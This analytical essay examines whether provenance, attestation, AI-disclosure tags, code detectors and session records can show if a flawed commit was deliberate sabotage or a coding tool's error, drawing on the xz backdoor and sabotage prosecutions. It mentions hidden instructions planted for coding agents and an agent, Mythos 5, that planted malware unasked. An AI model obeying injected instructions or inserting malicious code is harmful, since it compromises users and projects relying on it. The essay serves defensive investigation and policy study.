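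A match doesn't show that the source is safe, because both builders will reproduce any flaw in it. Many packages can't be compared at all, because a rebuilder has no source to start from. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* found that between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid link to a source repository.

### Four cases

The table compares these controls in four cases. In the last two, the change goes into the repository openly under the contributor's own account.

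| Control | Stolen account | Tampered build | Malicious maintainer | Honest contributor passing on an AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | Exposes a thief without the signing key | No help | Valid signature | Valid signature |
| Build provenance | Valid if the thief uses the normal build | Exposes a build from the wrong place; Level 3 also guards against interference | Valid attestation | Valid attestation |
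| Second approval of the code | Stops the thief unless the reviewer misses the flaw | No help | Approved if the reviewer misses the flaw | Approved if the reviewer misses the flaw |
| Staged publishing | Stops a thief without the second factor | Helps if the maintainer notices something wrong | Approved | Approved |
| Reproducible build | Match | Mismatch | Match | Match |

On 1 June 2026, someone used a compromised GitHub account to start Red Hat's normal build process and republished 32 packages with malware that stole passwords and keys. All 32 packages had valid attestations, according to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat* (2026).

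A maintainer who plants a flaw and a contributor who passes on a coding tool's mistake can both sign the commit, get an approval and publish through the proper workflow, and the resulting attestations may be identical. A signature shows who approved a change, but nothing in the record shows why. Provenance and attestation therefore can't refute the excuse that an AI wrote the flaw.

### The xz backdoor under these controls

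These controls would have exposed only part of the xz attack. If distributions had accepted only archives that a trusted service had built from the repository, they would have kept out the altered script that Tan put in the release archives. Comparing the archives with the repository could also have exposed the script. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records that Arch Linux switched to building from the repository on 28 March 2024, and that the Haiku operating system switched to repository snapshots two days later.

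The controls would not have exposed the malicious test files, because Tan had committed them openly with a maintainer's normal access. An attestation would have accurately identified the source, which contained those files. If Tan had committed the altered script too, every check would have passed.

A two-person rule might have stopped the test files, since Collin would have had to approve them, but a reviewer can't learn much from a file that has no source. The sandbox error might have gotten through even under that rule, since Collin probably missed it.

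CNCF TAG Security, a cloud-software group, makes a similar division in its catalogue of supply-chain attacks. Its entry *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* attributes the attack mainly to a malicious maintainer and notes that it also exploited trusted build and distribution mechanisms. Attestation deals with the build and distribution, but the approvals it records include those of a malicious maintainer.

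### A malicious package with valid provenance

On 28 August 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen, a code-generation tool with about 671,000 monthly downloads on npm. Sharma (2026) found in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* that the project's release workflow didn't check who was starting it, so an outsider could run it on their own code without a maintainer's password or a long-lived token.

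The release "shipped with valid npm provenance", according to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*. The provenance correctly recorded that GitHub Actions had built the package with the real repository's release workflow. It did not show that a maintainer had wanted the release or that anyone had reviewed the code. Sharma found no reviewed source release that matched the malicious versions.

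The package's size and files were easier to interpret. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) reports that the last clean version was 232 kilobytes, while a malicious one was 6.4 megabytes and had two extra files. A rebuild from the project's reviewed source should have produced a package without those files. Someone reported the attack 18 minutes after the first malicious version appeared, and all ten malicious versions were gone from npm within about three hours. If the project had allowed its workflow only to stage releases, those versions would have waited for a maintainer's approval.

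The maintainer's repair commit describes a workflow that had no check on who could trigger it. Provenance can't show whether that security flaw was deliberate. Neither Sharma nor SafeDep suggests that it was, but a saboteur could have blamed it on a coding tool, as one could have with the workflow in the Nx attack.

### What is left after ruling out outsiders

The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland complains that people treat provenance as a strong defense against current attacks when it isn't one. Defenders of attestation mostly accept that it can't judge a package. SLSA describes provenance as a record of what happened and leaves users to decide, under their own policies, whether that was good enough. Defenders can still argue that if the records rule out a stolen account and a tampered build, the person who submitted a flaw can no longer say that somebody else did it.

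How much attestations help establish that a contributor planted a flaw depends on the other explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an outsider was responsible, a 10% chance that the contributor planted the flaw and a 40% chance that it was an honest error. If attestations rule out the outsider, the other two probabilities double, to 20% for sabotage by the contributor and 80% for an honest error, which is still four times as likely.

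Attestation is most useful for proving intent when the code is obviously malicious. In the xz case, the decoded files ruled out an honest error, so good evidence that nobody had taken over Tan's account would have been almost enough to prove that Tan intended the sabotage. Attestation is least useful for a bugdoor, because the code itself could pass for an honest mistake.

Provenance and attestation also rarely rule out an outsider completely. Malware on a developer's computer can sign commits and approve releases in the developer's name. Phishing is a smaller risk for people whose login method resists it. PyPI said more than 52% of its active users had such a method by the end of 2025. The Fedora contributor's claim that someone had stolen his credentials would have been easier to judge if the project had known how well he protected them.

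Attestation also links repeated acts to one account. A contributor who has signed twenty commits will find it hard to disown just one, and a history that nobody can rewrite gives the project a reliable list of commits to re-examine. Because the list covers only that account, it can miss some of a group's work, as the kernel developers' list did after the University of Minnesota affair.

### Pseudonyms and real names

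None of these controls requires a real name. A "trusted person" in SLSA is a human whom the project has authorized, and platforms identify people by their logins, so Tan would have qualified. The authorization rule also depends on each account belonging to a different person, so projects following SLSA are supposed to make sure that nobody controls several accounts with review rights. It's hard to see how a volunteer maintainer could verify that about people they have only met by email. If Tan had persuaded Collin to let Hans Jansen approve changes, and the same person was behind both accounts, one person could have satisfied a two-person rule.

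This is a good argument for verifying the identities of at least those who can approve changes or publish releases. A saboteur with a verified identity risks prosecution and can't easily start again under another name, whereas whoever played Jia Tan still can.

Debian, which distributes xz, does something close to this. A new developer needs a cryptographic key that at least two existing members have signed, according to a passage from Debian's wiki quoted on Hacker News. But the rule covers Debian's own developers, not the people who write the thousands of programs it packages, and Debian included the compromised xz releases in its development versions.

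The case against compulsory real names is also strong. Some volunteers have good reasons to hide who they are, such as a hostile government or a disapproving employer, and small projects are poorly equipped to store copies of passports safely. The rule would probably deter honest volunteers more than spies, since an intelligence agency can supply a false passport or recruit someone with a real one. SLSA avoids the problem with the principle "trust code, not individuals", because people make mistakes, lose passwords and sometimes act maliciously, while anyone can analyze code. This approach works well for catching tampered packages, but it is poorly suited to judging whether a suspected bugdoor was deliberate.

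For most contributors, a pseudonym with a long public record is probably enough, because a maintainer has to approve their changes. Verifying identity is easier to justify for the few people who can release software that millions of machines depend on. Even then, a verified name mainly helps investigators decide whom to question. The cryptocurrency company whose employee blamed an AI for a wallet address already knew who had submitted the code. If a verified maintainer lets a coding agent use their account, the signatures will carry the maintainer's name whether or not the maintainer read the code. Only a separate record of the agent's instructions could show what the maintainer asked for.

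## Recording what the AI wrote and what it was asked to write

Few projects have any record of what a contributor asked an AI tool to do. Some have a line in the commit message saying that a tool helped. Without that line, an investigator can try to tell from the code whether a model wrote it. A full record of the session is much better evidence of intent than either, but it is the hardest to get.

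### Disclosure lines in commits

A disclosure line is ordinary text at the end of a commit message. Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" line with their own name by default, which the user can edit or delete. The Linux kernel project chose "Assisted-by". According to LWN, kernel developer Sasha Levin first tried "Co-developed-by" in 2025, and David Hildenbrand, another developer, suggested "Assisted-by" instead.

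The original format gave the name of the tool and the version of the model. On the Linux kernel mailing list, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for this. Developers could find the commits a model might have affected if a copyright ruling went against it, or if it proved prone to certain security flaws. Corbet would not guess whether either use would ever matter in practice.

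Knowing which model a contributor used would help an investigator check whether the AI was to blame for a mistake, because some models make a given mistake far more often than others. But developers disliked naming models. Theodore Ts'o pointed out on the Linux kernel mailing list that some people might be using unreleased products whose names were not public. Christian Brauner, another maintainer, called the names free advertising. By September 2026 the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation no longer asked contributors to name the model, only to write "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model).

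Most Linux kernel contributors who used AI seem not to have disclosed it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) relays LWN's count for the 7.3 development cycle, in which 1,884 of 18,533 commits, or about 10%, had a disclosure tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used AI models. If AI helped with even half of the commits, about four out of five of those had no tag. Some contributors had never read the disclosure rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches, so some disclosures could be lost. A missing tag is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote the code.

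Having the tag helps only a little more. Hildenbrand wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that without it he could not tell whether or how a contributor had used AI, and that with it he still could not tell how. Another developer asked on the same list how much help should trigger the tag, giving as examples a patch that a model wrote in one go and a patch that a model wrote but the contributor carefully reviewed. Those two contributors would know very different amounts about any flaw in their patches.

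A saboteur can also write a flaw by hand and falsely tag it as AI-written, which puts the excuse on record before anyone asks for one. An excuse recorded that early deserves very little weight, because a careful saboteur would know that it sounds more sincere than one made after an accusation.

### What projects ask for in late 2026

At a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026, about 30 senior kernel developers agreed to drop the tag after Corbet argued that the project should either enforce the rule or abolish it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Levin's proposal to remove the tag also mentioned contributors who deliberately left it out. By early November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer included the section on the tag.

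The rest of that document still applies. A person must review all AI-generated code, sign off on the change and take full responsibility for it, and an AI agent must never add the sign-off itself. This usefully settles who is responsible for a flaw, but a contributor can accept that responsibility and still deny having planted the flaw deliberately.

Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, argued that the project still needed to set clear expectations about AI use. Torvalds replied that he expects people to understand their code, whatever tools they use. The same week, Torvalds submitted a set of patches and said that Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction. Reviewers found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Torvalds had been open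 about the tool and had run the benchmarks himself but still missed the bug, which shows how an honest expert can submit an AI tool's mistake.

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a serious defect. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and the Prague meeting suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Public archives keep those emails, but someone starting from a commit has to find the right one. Less information is also lost than LPAR implies, because nine in ten commits already had no tag.

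Other projects refuse all AI-written code. Open Source Says No, an online catalogue, listed 22 of them on 11 November 2026, including the web engine Servo, the photo manager immich and the operating system Redox OS. The C library collection stb also rejects code that an AI tool has only reviewed. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. That seems exaggerated, since Hora and Robbes found that few popular repositories had an AI policy and most of those policies allowed AI assistance.

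In a project that bans AI-written code, a contributor who says "the AI wrote it" admits to breaking a contribution rule, which a saboteur would happily do to avoid a worse charge. A ban may also hurt honest contributors, because someone who used an AI tool against the rules has a reason to delete the history that could later clear them.

AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a policy that any project can adopt, forbids notes about AI tools. Contributors must be able to explain their code line by line, but the policy promises that nobody will ask what happens on their machines. This is a reasonable way to protect privacy and keep reviewers focused on the code. It would also stop a maintainer who suspected a planted flaw from asking what happened on the contributor's machine, which would be the most useful question.

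### Detecting AI-written code

Without an honest disclosure, an investigator could look for traces of the model in the code. Wang and colleagues describe two approaches, the first of which is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model's provider builds into the output. A watermark can be reliable, but it requires the provider's cooperation and is hard to trace once people copy fragments of the code. It also can't help identify code from models that don't add one.

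The second approach needs no cooperation. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to look for differences between how people and models write code. The classifier may measure how complex the code is, how often certain symbols appear, or how predictable the text is to a language model. Some classifiers also compare the code's structure.

The detector that Wang and colleagues built for their survey of GitHub works in two steps. If the most cautious of five existing detectors is more than 90% confident that a model wrote a file, the file gets the label "AI" immediately. Otherwise the detector takes a weighted average in which the cautious detector counts twice:

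score = (2 × s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) ÷ 6

The detector labels a file "AI" if it scores at least 0.53 and "human" otherwise. Both steps were necessary. Without the first, the detector labelled nearly every file as AI and its accuracy fell to about 51%, roughly chance. Without the second, it missed almost all the AI-written files.

Even the complete detector is right only about 72% of the time, so it is about 2.5 times more likely to label a file "AI" if a model wrote it than if a person did. An investigator who initially considered AI and human authorship equally likely should put the chance of AI authorship at about 72% after an "AI" label and 28% after a "human" one. A "human" label is therefore too weak as evidence to contradict a contributor who says a tool wrote the code.

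The detector could easily be less accurate on disputed code than on its test set. The AI half of that set came from 11 models completing 165 assigned tasks, and the human half was more than a decade old. Each file was supposed to be entirely one or the other, so the test did not measure accuracy on files that a model drafted and a person then edited. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers tend to do poorly on unfamiliar code and can be fooled by deliberate disguise.

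The detector also evaluates whole files, whereas a planted flaw may be a single character, like the typo that disabled the sandbox check in xz. A measure of overall style is unlikely to find one line that a person changed in an otherwise AI-written file.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written code could not show whether a flaw was deliberate, because it would give the same label to a flaw that a contributor requested and one that the tool produced by accident. It could at most catch a contributor who blamed an AI for code written by hand, and that person might have been covering up an embarrassing mistake.

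### What a session record contains

A session record contains the prompts, the tool's answers, the files it read and the edits that followed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks for a modest version of this. It encourages contributors to name their tools, describe which parts of the change came from them and explain how they tested it. If a few prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include them, and after a longer session they should include a summary. According to Linuxiac, the decision to drop the tag did not change these guidelines.

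Konstantin Ryabitsev, the developer of b4, took a simpler approach and had his agent add a note to each commit describing what it had done, such as designing, coding or writing tests. He found this easy to set up. The note is more informative than a bare "Assisted-by" tag and takes the contributor no extra time. But it is a short description that someone can change, and it leaves out what the agent was asked to do.

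A complete transcript is usually too long for a commit message, so a project could store it in a separate archive or in Git notes, which attach text to a commit without altering the commit. In either case, the contributor supplies the transcript and can edit it before submitting it. A signature from the model's provider could show that nobody had altered the transcript, much as a build attestation does for a package.

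The AI provider may also have its own copy of the conversation, which a contributor would find much harder to alter. Retention periods vary by provider, product, contract and user settings, and some business customers arrange for providers to keep nothing. If a flaw goes unnoticed for years, as the suspicious change to libarchive did, the provider could easily have deleted its copy by then.

### What a full record could distinguish

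With a complete and genuine record, an investigator can compare the request, the tool's answer and the code that the contributor submitted.

| How the flaw arose | Request | Tool's answer | Submitted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contributor asked for it | Calls for the flaw | Flawed | Flawed |
| The tool produced it unasked | Ordinary | Flawed | Flawed |
| The contributor added it afterwards | Ordinary | Sound | Flawed |

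A prompt asking the AI for the flaw is the strongest evidence of intent that an investigator is likely to find. The investigator still has to read it in context, because people who test security tools also ask for flawed code. If the contributor gives that explanation, the investigator would then ask why they submitted the flawed code to a project that had not agreed to a test.

If the flaw appears in the submitted code but not in the recorded AI output, the excuse that the AI wrote it is false. That doesn't prove sabotage, because someone could innocently delete a check that a coding tool had included, just as the Debian developer innocently disabled two lines of OpenSSL. Falsely blaming the AI would be more incriminating than the edit, provided the contributor remembered who had written the line.

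The middle row is the hardest to judge, since the contributor may have noticed the tool's mistake and decided to keep it. The rest of the session can help show whether they did, but only if the record continues past the tool's first answer. A contributor who never opened the file probably didn't know about the flaw, while one who read the tool's warning about it or rejected an offer to fix it would have a lot more to explain.

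Someone other than the contributor may also have instructed the tool. People have planted hidden instructions for coding agents in text on GitHub, so a record should include everything the agent read as well as what its user typed. Otherwise the contributor could look responsible for a flaw that a stranger requested.

### Running the prompt again

A recorded prompt also lets an investigator rerun the request and count how often the tool produces the same flaw. This adds little when the transcript is genuine, because the tool's recorded answer already shows where the flaw came from. Rerunning is more useful if only the prompt survives, or if someone may have altered the transcript.

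No published study appears to have done this with the prompt behind a real disputed flaw. Surikov's repeated runs used prompts from a research collection. The closest real case is the UK AI Security Institute's investigation of Mythos 5. That investigation depended on having the agent's records and being able to run the same model, and a volunteer maintainer would often have neither.

An investigator can easily read too much into a flaw that doesn't reappear when the model is run again. If a model makes a mistake with probability *p* each time, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A mistake that occurs in 5% of answers has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. An investigator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

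The rerun also has to match the original conditions. The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model, and the agent's answer may have depended on other files in the project at the time. For long sessions, the kernel's guidelines request only a summary, which may omit the details that caused the error.

### Objections to keeping records

Privacy is the most obvious objection. People type half-formed ideas into coding tools, along with passwords, customers' data and remarks about colleagues. Ts'o's point about unreleased models applies even more strongly to full transcripts, since a company's prompts may describe products it has not announced. If a project published every session, many employers would probably forbid their staff to contribute.

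Records can also be incomplete in ways that favor the person who supplies them. A contributor who used two tools may hand over the history of only one, or may show one session out of several. Someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no copy with a provider and can delete the local history. Many people run models locally to save money or protect their data, so a missing record is not a sign of guilt. A project that treated it as one would mostly punish careful people and those with badly configured software.

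Volunteers would have to do the extra work. A contributor might spend hours removing private material from a transcript, and a maintainer would then have to read it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer has already quit over the time wasted on poor AI-written patches. Asking maintainers to read the conversations behind the patches as well would be unrealistic.

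A project could avoid most of this by leaving the transcript with the contributor and asking only for its checksum when the change is submitted. If a dispute arose, the contributor could show the transcript to one trusted investigator, who would check it against the checksum. The public would learn nothing from the checksum, and maintainers would have nothing to read unless something went wrong. A match would prove that the transcript had not changed since the day of submission, but not that the contributor had kept every session or left the text unedited before then.

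Such a scheme would mainly help honest people. A coding tool that saved its sessions automatically could help clear someone wrongly accused of planting a flaw, as Git's log helped clear Kees Cook. A saboteur would probably switch the feature off, and so would many contributors who value their privacy. It therefore makes more sense to require records from the few people and agents who can release widely used software than from everyone who sends in a patch.

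## How intent is proved in court and which rules do without it

The main US law against computer sabotage is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its text on the government site govinfo covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. In practice, that includes nearly every machine connected to the internet. Anyone who submits a commit knows they are sending code, so a trial over a planted flaw would mostly be about whether they intended the damage.

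### Intent, recklessness and negligence

People intend damage when they act in order to cause it. They are reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A contributor who suspects that a coding tool got a login check wrong but submits the code unread to save time is reckless, while one who never considered the possibility is at most negligent.

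A contributor who noticed the tool's mistake and kept quiet is harder to classify. They intended harm if they planned to use the flaw later, but were reckless if they could not be bothered to fix it.

The Act also punishes reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. That does not cover a careless pull request sent through the normal route. The offense of intentional damage also doesn't seem to cover an agent that plants malware unasked, as Mythos 5 did, unless a person meant it to happen. Attempts are crimes too, according to a guide from the Congressional Research Service, so a saboteur may still be guilty if the planted flaw is caught before it does any damage.

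State laws can be narrower. In the Iowa Court of Appeals' *State of Iowa vs. Eddie Tipton* (2016), the jury instructions on tampering with lottery equipment required proof that the defendant intentionally tampered with a computer and meant to influence who won the prize. A programmer who broke the lottery's computer by accident, or out of spite with no interest in the prize, would not be guilty of this offense.

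Prosecutors have to prove all this beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts do not put a number on that standard, but the 67% probability of sabotage in the invented Bayes' rule example would fall well short of it. Prosecutors can still prove intent without a confession, because a jury may infer it from circumstances.

### A kill switch with its author's initials

Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, began sabotaging its systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and his access to them. The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer’s Computer Systems and Deleting Data* describes code that crashed servers by starting new threads (tasks that run in parallel) without ever ending them, a mistake Java programmers also make by accident.

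Lu's kill switch had no such innocent explanation. It locked out all users if the company disabled his account, and he had named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's directory of user accounts. It activated when the company dismissed him in September 2019 and affected thousands of people. He had given other code a Japanese name meaning "destruction" and a Chinese one that the department translates as "sleep" or "lethargy".

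Investigators also found that he had searched the internet for ways to gain higher privileges, hide running processes and delete files quickly. On the day he had to return his laptop, he deleted encrypted data and ran a command that stopped forensic software from recovering it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. A developer might look up how to delete files for good reasons, so the searches were much stronger evidence of intent alongside the kill switch than they would have been alone.

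A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. An FBI official said afterwards that Lu was "intent on inflicting widescale damage to his employer with reckless disregard", which combines intent and recklessness, two states of mind that the statute treats separately.

### Failures that brought in paid work

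For about two years, David Tinley's sabotage looked like ordinary malfunction. He designed programs for Siemens in Pennsylvania as a contract employee. Starting around 2014, he planted hidden instructions, called logic bombs, that made the programs fail after a certain date. The US Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Intentionally Damaged Computers by Planting Logic Bombs* (2019) reports that Siemens did not know the cause and had Tinley fix the failures.

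The programs were spreadsheets for managing orders, according to SecurityWeek, which relays a report by Law360. Siemens paid Tinley for the repairs. Its staff found the logic bombs in May 2016, when he was out of town and had to give them the password that unlocked the files.

Several of Tinley's programs stopped working on set dates without Siemens knowing they would, and he then took money to repair them. Plenty of legitimate software also stops on a set date, such as a trial version that expires, but Tinley would have found the secrecy and the paid repairs much harder to explain. He pleaded guilty in July 2019, so no jury had to decide how much the dates proved. According to the US Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), a judge sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him $7,500.

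### A conviction without the code

Eddie Tipton worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association and wrote the program that picked the winning numbers for several US lotteries. In December 2010 someone in Des Moines bought a ticket that won $16.5 million. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay because the people claiming the prize would not identify the buyer. In October 2014 investigators released a video of the purchase, and a lottery employee in Maine recognized Tipton. By then the lottery had retired and wiped both machines that could have drawn the numbers.

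The prosecution therefore had no malicious code to show the jury. *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, the state supreme court's opinion as published by FindLaw, lists the evidence prosecutors had instead. Tipton had entered the draw room on 20 November 2010 to change the machines' clocks, and the security camera recorded only about one second per minute that day. He had told a coworker he could install a self-destructing rootkit, software that secretly changes how a computer works. He told investigators he was in Houston on the day of the purchase. His lawyer called the case speculation, but the jury convicted him in 2015.

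Investigators later recovered a machine that had drawn numbers in Wisconsin. According to the ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged*, it contained code that, on three days of the year, used an algorithm Tipton knew. When investigators recreated the draws, the machine produced the same winning numbers. This is hard to explain as an ordinary bug, which could make a random number generator predictable but would be unlikely to do so on only three particular days and make the programmer's friends rich.

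Tipton pleaded guilty in June 2017 to ongoing criminal conduct. He admitted that he wrote code that let him predict winning numbers and that he shared the prizes, according to the Associated Press' *Mastermind of lottery fraud admits he rigged jackpots*. He said he thought he was using a loophole and did not believe it was illegal. He still conceded the intent that mattered, which was to predict the numbers. The Daily Herald reports that he later claimed to be innocent and tried to undo the plea.

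The admission also suggests that the first jury may have understood his purpose but been mistaken about his method. Prosecutors had accused him of tampering with the Iowa machines on one day in November 2010, but he admitted supplying numbers for a jackpot as early as 2005.

Less than a week before the plea, the Iowa Supreme Court overturned his original convictions. It dismissed the tampering charge because the state had brought it too late, and sent the other charge back for a new trial, according to a summary by Midpage (2017). The state had three years to bring the charge, and a bugdoor can easily go unnoticed for that long. The limit could be extended for fraud only if investigators had been diligent.

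### What proved intent

| Evidence | Lu | Tinley | Tipton |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the code | Kill switch tied to his own account, incriminating names | Failure after set dates | Predictable numbers on three days a year |
| Searches and remarks | Hiding processes, deleting files | None reported | Talk of a self-destructing rootkit |
| Grievance or money | Reduced role at work | Paid repairs | Shared jackpots |
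| Timing | Lockout on dismissal | Repeated failures | Six payouts, all drawn on one of two calendar dates |
| Conduct | Destroyed data | Made repairs while Siemens did not know the cause | Denied buying the ticket |

All three men wrote their code before AI coding tools were in common use. Blaming such a tool could have explained the runaway threads and perhaps an expiry date. But there would have been no reason for a tool to check whether Davis Lu was still employed unless someone had asked it to, and the excuse would not have explained the paid repairs or the shared jackpots.

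These cases are still a poor guide to how a bugdoor prosecution would go. Each program looked deliberate as soon as someone read the relevant lines, and each defendant was an insider whose employer knew his name. Saboteurs who leave less evidence are also less likely to end up in court. If prosecutors had only something like the sandbox typo in xz and a contributor who blamed an AI, they would find it much harder to get a conviction.

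Prosecutors, unlike maintainers, can get a warrant. They could use the same powers that uncovered Lu's searches to find a prompt to an AI. A defendant does not have to prove that an AI wrote the flaw, but a jury may disbelieve that claim if no evidence supports it.

### Who pays for a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products, including software, whether or not they were at fault, so the person harmed does not have to prove intent. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date.

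Suppose a stranger exploits a flaw in a home camera's login and wipes the owner's family videos. The owner has to prove that the camera was defective, that the damage happened and that the defect caused the damage. It makes no difference whether a spy, a tired employee or a coding agent wrote the faulty line. The manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party, such as the intruder or a saboteur, contributed to the damage.

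A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that its own reviewers missed a well-hidden flaw should not be enough, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered it.

The directive also helps claimants get evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Those records might include a commit history or AI session logs, so a compensation claim could turn up evidence of intent even though the claim doesn't require it.

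Many victims of a supply-chain attack would get nothing from these rules. Only individuals can claim compensation, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used professionally. The directive also protects volunteers by excluding open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds a volunteer's library into its product is still liable for that product.

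By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the directive into national law, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the 27 member states by the law firm Reed Smith. Separate liability rules for AI are further off. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring them back.

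### What manufacturers must report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with security before and after anyone is harmed. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (for vulnerabilities) or within a month (for incidents).

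The Act's heavier requirements start on 11 December 2027, according to a post quoted in *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act does not treat people who only contribute code to someone else's open-source project as manufacturers. It also puts lighter duties on foundations that support such projects than on companies that sell products.

A company must report an exploited flaw whether or not anyone planted it. Neither the Act nor the directive determines whether a suspected saboteur goes to prison or loses commit access. If a manufacturer compensates its customers and can find the saboteur, it may be able to sue them under national law.

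### Answering for code nobody read

The Linux kernel project puts full responsibility for AI-written code on the person who submits it. There are good arguments for treating submitters as if they had written the code, even if they never read it. They chose the tool, could have read the output, and asked other people to rely on it. A more forgiving rule would reward contributors for knowing as little as possible about what they submit, which would help saboteurs.

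On the other side, an unpaid volunteer may be unable to spot a subtle flaw, which even professional reviewers often miss. The maintainer also accepted the code. The company that sells the coding tool earns money from it and probably knows far more about how often it fails than the volunteer does. If the contributor unknowingly used a model that someone had altered, blaming them for the backdoor would be unfair.

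People who write bugs by hand have to fix them and may lose their colleagues' trust, but nobody treats them as saboteurs. It is fair to hold contributors to the same standard for AI-written code, and doing so does not turn carelessness into intent. US courts do, however, treat someone as knowing a fact if that person thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This rule could cover a contributor who suspected a backdoor and chose not to look, but not everyone who skims a long patch.

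A project can also withdraw commit access from people who repeatedly submit code they have not read, without proving anything worse than carelessness. Under such a rule, "the AI wrote it and I never looked" would be a reason to remove them. Some honest contributors would lose their access, but that is a much smaller injustice than calling a careless volunteer a criminal.
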